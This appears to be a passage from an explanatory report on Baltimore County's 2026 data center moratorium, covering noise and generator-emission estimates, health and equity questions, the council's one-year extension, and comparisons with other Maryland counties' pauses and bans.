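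Klareich agreed with the interviewer that cooling water can contain chemicals that kill microbes and prevent corrosion, as well as metals picked up from the equipment. Closed-loop systems have this problem too, because operators eventually have to replace the fluid. The wastewater is much less of a threat to streams if it reaches a treatment plant that can handle it than if it spills into a storm drain.

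Joshua Long, the Woodlawn organizer, had also warned of "heat island effects." Spread over the 42-acre site, 120 megawatts of heat is about 700 watts per square meter, nearly four times the year-round average for sunlight on the same land. Wind would dilute it quickly, though. As a rough estimate, if a light breeze of 3 meters per second mixed all the heat into a layer of air 400 meters wide and 100 meters deep, that air would warm by about 1.5 degrees Fahrenheit, with less warming farther away. Evaporative cooling would warm the nearby air less because much of the heat would leave in water vapor.

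### Constant noise

Fans, pumps and chillers run day and night, so neighbors hear them far more often than they hear generators. Klareich said even a busy road gets quieter at 2 a.m., while a data center has "no letup." Klareich also said some people had moved their bedrooms into their basements to escape the hum.

On a trip to Loudoun County, someone in Klareich's group measured 88 decibels at a data center's fence, across the street from houses. The reading came from a phone and included traffic, so it is weak evidence of the data center's own noise. A more useful figure comes from a news article in public comments to Frederick County. Dale Browne, who lives near several data centers in Manassas, Virginia, said that Amazon had reduced its noise there in September 2024 and that the noise had averaged 62 decibels since. Lowering that to the 55 decibels Baltimore County staff proposed would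 mean removing about 80% of the remaining sound energy.

A developer who plans for noise from the start may do much better. The *Preliminary Sound Impact Assessment* (2026) for a project elsewhere predicted 45 decibels at the nearest home during normal operation. The engineers used a standard method for calculating how sound travels outdoors and manufacturers' data for low-noise equipment. The prediction doesn't cover emergencies, but it suggests that a limit of 55 decibels for cooling equipment is realistic.

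Walls can also reduce noise. Government Technology reported that Frederick County's Planning Commission approved three more buildings at the Aligned data center near Adamstown, with limits on noise. The site's design includes concrete walls to muffle the sound. Walls work best when they block the direct path between a machine and a listener, so they are less effective against noise from rooftop fans or for people on upper floors.

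#### Why a decibel limit can miss a hum

Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, or dBA, which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because people hear them less well. A 100-hertz hum at 70 decibels counts as about 51 dBA. It would meet a 55 dBA limit, but a resident might still hear it through a closed window because walls and glass block low sounds poorly.

Commenting on Montgomery County's proposed rules, Amos (2026) argued that simple dBA readings do not adequately capture the constant low "rumble" that people near data centers complain about, and recommended that the county do more research before it set a standard. Baltimore County could address the rumble by adding a separate limit for low-pitched sound.

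### Generator noise

The draft's figure of 105 decibels for backup generators says little about what neighbors would hear, because WMAR-2 News did not report how far from the generator that level applies. In the open, sound from a single small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The formula is:

level at the home = level at the measuring point − 20 × log₁₀(distance to the home ÷ distance to the measuring point)

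The draft would keep data centers 750 feet from homes, which is 228.6 meters. If a generator produces 105 decibels at one meter, the level at 750 feet is:

105 − 20 × log₁₀(228.6 ÷ 1) = 105 − 47.2 = 57.8 decibels

That is slightly above the proposed limit. The sound would not fall to 55 decibels until about 1,040 feet. The answer changes greatly if the 105 decibels means something else:

| Meaning of "105 decibels" | Level at 750 feet |
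|---|---|
| The machine's total sound power | 50 |
| The level at 1 meter (about 3 feet) | 58 |
| The level at 3 meters (about 10 feet) | 67 |
| The level at 7 meters (about 23 feet) | 75 |
| The level at 15 meters (about 50 feet) | 81 |

Sound power, in the first row, is the total sound a machine gives off, also measured in decibels. That row assumes the generator stands on hard, open ground. The fourth row matters because manufacturers often rate generator noise at 7 meters. But 105 decibels is plausible right beside a large engine with no enclosure, so one meter is a reasonable guess for the measuring distance.

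A data center also needs many generators. If each produced 2.5 megawatts, the Woodlawn site would need 60 of them to replace its full 150 megawatts. Sixty equally loud generators at the same distance are about 18 decibels louder than one, so the noise would rise from 58 decibels to 76. The site would then have to cut the noise by 21 decibels to meet the limit.

The real level would probably be lower than 76, because some generators would be farther away and buildings would block part of the sound. Mufflers and enclosures can also provide much of the reduction, and an operator could test the generators one at a time. 750 feet is not enough by itself, but it could be with good equipment.

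#### Emergencies and tests

Published accounts of the draft do not mention an exemption for emergencies. Without one, a data center could violate the limit by running its generators during a long power failure, when shutting them down might interrupt services that people need. If an exemption also covered tests, the limit would not apply to the generators at all.

A compromise recommendation published by Frederick County (2024) would let noise rise temporarily, up to a limit that the county would set between 55 and 65 dBA. A single generator at 58 decibels would meet a limit of 65 dBA, but 60 unmuffled generators would exceed it.

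The same document recommended keeping places such as schools 2.5 miles from data centers. If a school was already within that distance, the developer would pay into a fund to reduce the noise. A 2.5-mile rule would cover almost 20 square miles around each school, so it would probably rule out every site in suburban Baltimore County.

The Maryland General Assembly considered *House Bill 1534*, which would have prohibited routine generator tests from 7:30 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. on weekdays. This would keep classrooms quieter but move the tests to evenings, nights and weekends, when more residents are home. If a county rule also banned tests at night, operators would be left with a few hours in the early evening and on weekends. The legislature's record of the bill, *Data Centers* (2026), lists a House hearing scheduled for March 10 as the last action.

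### Generators and air pollution

Backup generators usually burn diesel, which produces soot and nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles, sometimes many miles away. A data center that runs on grid power emits very little on site when its generators are off, though power plants elsewhere may emit more to supply it.

Operators have to test the generators regularly so they will start in an emergency, but it is less clear how often they do so. In February 2025 testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, Nature Forward cited estimates of once a month and asked what would happen when dozens of data centers all tested their generators. Klareich added that diesel engines pollute most when starting and idling, so short tests can pollute more than their length suggests.

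Federal rules have long let emergency generators run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and without limit in a real emergency. The Maryland Department of the Environment says state air permits also control how long and at what capacity a data center's generators can run.

The type of engine matters as much as the hours. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency sorts diesel engines into tiers, and its standards for large generators allow about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour in Tier 2 and 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides in Tier 4. Emergency generators can generally meet the older Tier 2 standard. If the Woodlawn generators supplied 120 megawatts, the limits would allow roughly these emissions:

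| Running time per year | Tier 2 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (one hour a month) | 10 tons | 1 ton |
| 100 hours | 85 tons | 9 tons |

The table overstates the pollution from tests that use less than full power. It may also overstate the benefit of Tier 4 engines, because their pollution controls work poorly until the exhaust is hot, which may take most of a short test.

House Bill 1534 would have required Tier 4 generators within a mile of a home or school, and on-site batteries at any data center that needs more than 50 megawatts. Both rules would have covered Woodlawn. Klareich suggested that counties ask for batteries to supply half of emergency power, but warned that batteries can leak and are hard to recycle. The accounts of Baltimore County's draft do not mention a generator or battery requirement, though these could reduce pollution much more than a slightly wider buffer would.

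#### How a permit works in practice

Amazon's new data center campus in Frederick shows how the state reviews generators. The Maryland Department of the Environment held a public meeting in Adamstown on December 8, 2025. In its *Response to Comments* (2026), the department concluded that the generators would not violate any applicable air pollution rules. It issued the permit on March 25, 2026, and residents could appeal to a court.

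In *Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center* (2026), the Maryland Department of the Environment said it was confident that the permit protected public health. The permit gives residents enforceable limits, but a project can meet every air rule and still add pollution to a neighborhood that already has a lot. This is one reason for the county to consider a site's surroundings before the state reviews the generators.

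#### What is known about health

Diesel exhaust is harmful at high enough doses. It can make asthma worse, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency has classified it as a cause of cancer since 2012, largely because of studies of workers who breathed it for years. People near a data center would breathe much less than those workers did, so the studies cannot show how many neighbors would become ill.

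To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many hours the generators run, model where the wind carries the exhaust, count the people who breathe it, and apply what is known about how illness rises with exposure. Measuring the air before and after a data center opens would be better. For this reason, Klareich recommended that counties start monitoring the air early. Klareich also said there were no long-term studies of how living or going to school near a data center affects children.

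Statewide emissions totals do not show how much pollution reaches someone living near a data center. Virginia's total is high, but the state also has more than a quarter of the country's hyperscale data centers, according to a study reported in the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Virginia Data Centers Lead Country on Polluting Emissions, Electricity Use* (2026). The statewide study that lawmakers ordered in the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025) has a similar limit, because the risk in Woodlawn depends on the site's generators and on who lives downwind.

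Testing clean engines for a few hours a year would probably add little to the pollution that people near a major road already breathe. Dozens of older engines running through a long power failure would be much more worrying, especially for people with asthma.

### Who would live near the data centers

The 2024 law gives some support to Long's complaint about where developers were putting data centers, but not all the areas it opened are like Woodlawn.

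| Area | Under the 2024 law | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest, below Liberty Road | Open in the five listed zones | Woodlawn is mostly Black; Catonsville is mostly white |
| Southeast, beyond Pulaski Highway | Open in the five listed zones | Dundalk is mostly white, with a long history of heavy industry; Essex is more mixed |
| Rest of the county | Closed | Towson and the rural north are mostly white; Owings Mills has a large Black population |

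The boundary therefore does not simply divide Black communities from white ones. In the southeast, income and past pollution probably explain who would bear the burden better than race does. A steel mill operated at Sparrows Point, near Dundalk, for more than a century. The wealthier, mostly rural north was entirely closed to data centers.

Comparing whole corners of the county can also mislead, because data centers could go only in certain zones within them. For a better comparison, the county could map every eligible parcel and count the people living within half a mile. It could then compare their race, income and existing exposure to pollution with those of residents elsewhere.

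Woodlawn could count as underserved under Maryland's definition. Parts of Dundalk could too, because of low incomes, but parts of Catonsville might not.

#### Would the draft's rules change this?

The 750-foot buffer would protect people of any race or income, mainly from noise. It would also make large industrial tracts more attractive to developers, who could more easily build far enough from homes there. Some of the largest tracts are around Sparrows Point, so the rule could shift data centers away from places like Woodlawn and toward the southeast. Fewer people might live next to the data centers there, but many residents are already exposed to industry.

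Limiting data centers mainly to industrial land has a similar effect. Even if the council opened the whole county to them, developers would still have to build mostly where earlier governments had zoned land for industry.

Case-by-case review could counteract this by making approval slower and less certain in overburdened and underserved communities. Developers might then choose sites elsewhere, but only if approval was easier there and enough suitable land was available. Residents would also need evidence to persuade a judge. A developer can hire engineers to model noise and exhaust, while neighbors may have only their concerns and readings from a phone app.

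The county could make the hearings fairer by paying for an independent study of each site, including the pollution already there. A judge could then consider the data center's noise and exhaust together with those from nearby highways, factories and other data centers. Baltimore City's proposed health equity assessment would serve a similar purpose.

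## How did the Planning Board and the County Council respond?

On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after the hearing, the County Council extended its moratorium on data centers by one year. It did not adopt any of the draft report's rules, and as of November 10 it had no data center bill pending. The Planning Board's response is less clear.

### The Planning Board's report

The board had scheduled its vote on the report for September 17, two weeks after the hearing. The Banner reported in July that if the board approved the report, the recommendations would go to the council, which was due to receive them by October 1. It is unclear whether the board voted on schedule, how many members were in favor, or whether it changed the draft because of what residents said at the hearing.

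Two weeks was enough time to make small changes, such as widening the buffer around homes or requiring each data center to publish its water use. It was probably not enough to switch from regulation to a ban, which would have required a new definition of data centers and different legal arguments. The board could have postponed its vote only briefly. It had held its data center meetings on Thursdays, and the Thursday two weeks later was October 1, the day of the deadline.

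Missing the deadline would have had little practical effect. The pause was to end by January 1, 2027, regardless, so a late report would only have left the council less time to write rules. After September 22, the council had an extra year.

Councilman David Marks credited the board with the study, but his comment is not evidence that the board endorsed it. County staff had written the draft, and Marks made the comment ahead of a board meeting on it.

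### From six months to a year

In July, Marks announced a bill, which he intended to introduce in August, that would have extended the pause by six months, to about July 1, 2027. The incoming council would have had less than seven months to settle the rules while also passing its first budget.

By early September, Marks and some other council members had doubled the proposed extension to a year, WMAR-2 News reported.

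Council members did not explain the change in their published comments, but two things likely influenced it. Seven Democratic nominees for the new council had asked for a one-year extension on the same day that Marks proposed six months. Six months might also have looked short compared with the pauses other large counties had chosen that summer. Prince George's County approved a two-year pause on July 7, and Montgomery County replaced a six-month pause with an 18-month one on July 28.

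The county held a hearing on the extension around September 1, according to Modern Action's *Baltimore County Considers Extending Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a brief summary of a CBS News item. This was probably the council's work session, where members discuss a bill before voting on it, because September 1 was a Tuesday and the council held its work sessions on Tuesdays that fall.

That meeting, two days before the Planning Board's hearing, was only about how long the county should keep refusing permits.

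### The vote on Bill 79-26

Bill 79-26 extended the data center pause. CBS News had announced Monday, September 21, as the date of the vote, but Bansil reported the day after the vote that the bill had passed "on Tuesday night." *Baltimore County extends data center pause, advances Lutherville Station, renter protections* (Doyle, 2026) covered the same meeting, at which the council also voted on housing, trash and the county's inspector general.

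An account written after a meeting is better evidence of its date than an announcement written before it. The council usually votes on Mondays, as it did throughout October and November, but it probably moved this meeting because Monday, September 21, was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. That would explain the mistaken date in the announcement.

The vote margin is unclear, as is whether members amended the bill before passing it. Any amendments did not change the one-year duration that Marks and the others had proposed by early September.

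#### When the longer pause ends

The pause now runs to about the end of 2027. CBS News described the proposal as lasting "through the end of 2027," and one year from the original end date would be January 1, 2028.

The original moratorium also had a 90-day rule, which would have ended the pause on December 30, 2026, if the board delivered its study on October 1. Changing only the final date would not have prolonged the pause in that case. The council must have removed or rewritten the 90-day rule for the pause to last through 2027.

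#### Whether the extension took effect in time

The extension also had to take effect before the old pause ended. Even if the council and the county executive had used all the time the charter allows, Bill 79-26 would have become law by about October 4 and taken effect on November 18, about six weeks before the old pause could have expired.

The council therefore did not need the fifth vote that an earlier effective date requires.

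### The case for waiting and the case against

In July, Marks and Council Chair Mike Ertel wanted to leave the permanent rules to the next council instead of a lame-duck one. By September, Marks was also arguing that the public needed "much more of an opportunity to comment" on a subject involving land use, taxes and water.

The lame-duck argument is fairly strong. Several members were about to leave and would not have had to answer to voters for the results of any rules they passed in the fall. A new council could also have repealed those rules within months, which would have been bad for residents and developers.

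The argument about public comment is weaker. A longer pause gives the county time to hold more hearings but does not guarantee any. The county had also already heard a good deal from the public at the board's meetings in May and September.

Waiting also had political advantages for the members. The Banner noted in July that Marks's bill would ease the pressure to act on the report before the November election. Marks and Ertel were both running for reelection and were asking to leave the decision to the next council, on which they hoped to serve. Neither would have to take a position on a 750-foot buffer or a ban during the campaign.

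Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council, who had called the extension premature, questioned how members could propose one "without having the legitimate facts." The County Council had ordered the study so that it could make an informed decision, but the study had not arrived when the council proposed waiting another year.

Schulz was right that the County Council could have waited for the report, though only just. Suppose that a member had introduced the extension on October 5, four days after the report was due:

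1. The council would have held its final vote on November 2.
2. The county executive would have had until about November 14 to act.
3. The law would have taken effect 45 days later, on December 29.
4. The old pause would have ended on December 30.

Any delay would have left a period when the county had to issue permits under the 2024 rules, unless five members voted for an earlier effective date. The vote would also have taken place the night before the election. Extending the pause in September avoided both problems.

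The draft report had also been public since July, so members already knew roughly what they would be asked to consider. Marks wanted more time because the rules would be complicated, and the draft was enough to show that they would be. But it could not show that the council needed a full year rather than six months, so Schulz's objection on that point is harder to answer.

### Young, Jones and the county executive

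In July, Pat Young, who had sponsored the original moratorium, was waiting for the board's final recommendations. This put Young closer to Schulz than to Marks, at least on the order of steps. The September 22 vote came five days after the board's scheduled vote, so Young would have had little time to study a final version.

Julian Jones declined to comment in July. He had more reason than most members to avoid the subject because he was the Democratic nominee for county executive. He needed votes from residents who opposed data centers, and might also have wanted support from the construction unions that had asked in February for a shorter pause.

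"I don't know who would necessarily be against it," Ertel said of the extension in July, adding that every member "had concerns about these things." This was Ertel's guess, and three of the seven members did not respond to The Banner's questions.

County Executive Kathy Klausmeier, who was not running for a full term, could have vetoed the extension. She probably signed it or let it become law without her signature, because the council lists Bill 79-26 as adopted and keeps a separate list of vetoed bills.

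The draft report better indicates what the administration wanted in the long run, because the departments that prepared it work for the county executive. They recommended strict rules instead of a ban. However, their advice to the Planning Board is not a public position taken by the executive.

### Did the hearing influence the vote?

Marks had announced the plan for a longer pause seven weeks before the hearing, and Ertel had supported it immediately.

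The hearing probably did not affect the length of the extension either. WMAR-2 News reported the one-year proposal shortly before a Thursday Planning Board meeting, which could have been on September 3 or September 17. The report described the council's vote as coming "at the end of the month," which fits September 3 better. In that case, the council passed an extension of the same length that members had proposed before the hearing.

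A large crowd can still affect a vote by making wavering members less willing to oppose a bill. Showing that this happened would require a member who changed position after September 3, an amendment that matched what speakers had asked for, or a member who cited the testimony when voting. Young, who was undecided in July, would be the most interesting case. The published comments from council members contain no evidence of this kind.

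The months of opposition before the hearing probably mattered more than the hearing itself. The council passed its first moratorium two months after about 100 people came to a meeting in Woodlawn, and by July Ertel could not think of a colleague who would oppose a longer one. The council would probably have extended the moratorium even if no one had come to the September hearing.

The hearing's formal purpose was to inform the Planning Board, so any effect would be clearest in the board's final recommendations, which the new council can use when it writes the permanent rules.

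### The election and the new council

On November 3, 2026, county voters chose a new county executive and the enlarged, nine-member council that takes office on December 7.

Most members of the next council are likely to be new. Jones, Young and Izzy Patoka all entered the race for county executive, so at most four of the seven incumbents are likely to return, leaving at least five of the nine seats to newcomers. The election also decides whether Jones becomes county executive, who can veto the council's bills but does not vote on them.

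The outgoing council did not address the data center part of the 2024 law in its last weeks. In October, it took up only the battery storage part, with a bill on landscaping around storage sites.

As of November 10, the Baltimore County Council had listed 12 bills for a final vote on November 16, none with data centers in its title. The council had been voting on bills about four weeks after their introduction, so a bill introduced on November 16 would normally have come up for a vote on December 14, a week after the new council took office.

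#### What the new council can do

The old council had passed a one-year extension, so the Democratic nominees who had promised to seek one no longer needed to. They had not agreed on permanent rules. Only one of them, Shawn McIntosh, had called for a ban in their July statement, so a council majority that supported a long pause would not necessarily support a ban.

The county must enact new rules by November 16, 2027, for them to be in force by December 31. If the council takes four weeks and the executive takes up to 12 days, a member would need to introduce the bill by about October 7. The new council therefore has ten months to study the recommendations, hold any further hearings and write a bill. It could also vote for another extension.

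### How the county's pause compares with others in Maryland

Maryland counties have home-rule powers that Virginia counties lack, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, an overview by the law firm Venable. This is part of why Baltimore County was able to pause data centers. In July, supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, voted 6–1 to have staff study a pause on applications, but their attorney told them that moratoriums are generally illegal in the state. Loudoun had warned Baltimore County against by-right approval, but might not be able to pause applications while it corrects its own.

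#### Harford County's ban

Harford County went furthest. In June, its council unanimously banned data centers, passing a bill that County Executive Bob Cassilly had proposed a month earlier, according to CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*. Dozens of residents spoke in favor. It was an emergency bill, so it took effect as soon as Cassilly signed it.

Harford County residents, like those in Woodlawn, were fighting a specific project. The owner of a golf course had proposed a campus of hyperscale data centers, according to *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026). Bryan Cornell, one of the movement's two leaders, owned 17 acres next to the course. In mid-September, Harford was still the only Maryland county with a permanent ban.

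The biggest difference between Harford and Baltimore County may have been that Harford's government supported the ban. Even an official from its economic development office argued for it. In Baltimore County, staff recommended regulation, and council members mostly discussed how long to wait.

#### Anne Arundel County

In July, all of Anne Arundel County's council members introduced a bill to ban data centers by removing them from the county's lists of permitted uses. On September 21, the day before Baltimore County's vote, they unanimously turned to a moratorium instead, according to Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*. They passed the final version on October 5.

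Anne Arundel County Council's *Bill No. 63-26* (2026) ends the pause on January 31, 2028, or earlier if new rules based on a work group's advice take effect. The work group has 10 months to report. The law also repeals a property tax reduction for data centers. The Baltimore County draft has a similar rule against county incentives.

However, the pause did not start until November 26, more than four months after the bill's introduction, and developers who had filed plans by then could continue. Baltimore County avoided giving developers that extra time in February by making its moratorium retroactive to the day Young introduced it.

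The zoning changes in the Anne Arundel bill also offered a way to ban large data centers without banning every server room, by excluding equipment that supports a building's main use and takes up less than 2,500 square feet. Baltimore County's new council could adopt a similar exclusion if it wanted a ban, since the 2024 law's definition has no size limit.

#### Montgomery and Prince George's counties

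Montgomery County defines data centers by electricity demand instead of floor area. Its council set the minimum at 25 megawatts, The Banner reported. The Woodlawn proposal is six times that size, while a hospital's servers would fall far below that minimum.

Montgomery's experience also shows why it matters who orders a pause. County Executive Marc Elrich first imposed a six-month pause by executive order. Atmosphere Data Centers, which wants to build in Dickerson, appealed, arguing that Elrich had exceeded his authority. After public hearings, the council then passed an 18-month moratorium, a compromise between proposals for six months and two years. Council President Natali Fani-González said developers could not appeal it. Baltimore County's pause should also be hard to challenge as an overreach of executive authority, because the county's council passed it as a law.

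Montgomery's council also voted to keep companies from building data centers until it decides where to allow them, even if the pause ends first. In Baltimore County, if the council did not agree on new rules before the pause ended, the 2024 rules would apply again and allow data centers by right.

Prince George's County approved its two-year pause on July 7, according to AFRO American Newspapers' *Prince George’s County Council passes two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026). The resolution stops building permits, grading permits, and subdivision plans that include data centers, according to Prince George's County Council's *Meeting* (2026). County Executive Aisha Braveboy had imposed a pause in September 2025 that was supposed to last a few months, then extended it several times.

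Alexander Austin, who heads the Prince George's County chamber of commerce, told the council there that it had "spent an enormous amount of time studying the issue" and that two years was too long, The Banner reported. Schulz made a similar objection, but Austin's is stronger because a task force in Prince George's County had finished its work in November 2025.

The pauses in all three counties grew longer than officials first planned. Counting from January 5, 2026, Baltimore County's will have lasted almost two years by the end of 2027. Developers have some reason to doubt that any of these end dates is final.

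#### Howard and Frederick counties and Baltimore City

Howard County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026) combined a pause with a task force. The council amended the bill to let existing and previously approved data centers make changes. Its sponsor, Christiana Rigby, said this would allow smaller, older centers to upgrade, according to Streetcar Suburbs News. Councilmember Liz Walsh cast the only vote against the amendment and said it departed from the spirit of the bill.

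Frederick County, where Maryland's data center development had been concentrated, adopted a pause of only six months in early summer. The pause will end around the turn of the year unless the county extends it.

Baltimore City's one-year pause was Council Bill 26-0158, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council*. The council passed it on May 11, and Mayor Brandon Scott backed it, citing research by the NAACP (2026).

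| Jurisdiction | Measure | Length or end date | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County | Pause | End of 2027 | The 2024 rules apply again if the council does not replace them |
| Harford County | Ban | Permanent | Took effect when the county executive signed it |
| Anne Arundel County | Pause | January 31, 2028, at the latest | Developers with earlier applications can continue |
| Montgomery County | Pause | 18 months | No data centers afterward until the council decides where to allow them |
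| Prince George's County | Pause | Two years | Covers subdivision plans as well as permits |
| Howard County | Pause | Temporary, with a task force study | Existing data centers can make changes |
| Frederick County | Pause | Six months | Covers new proposals |
| Baltimore City | Pause | One year | Applies to data centers of 10 megawatts or more |
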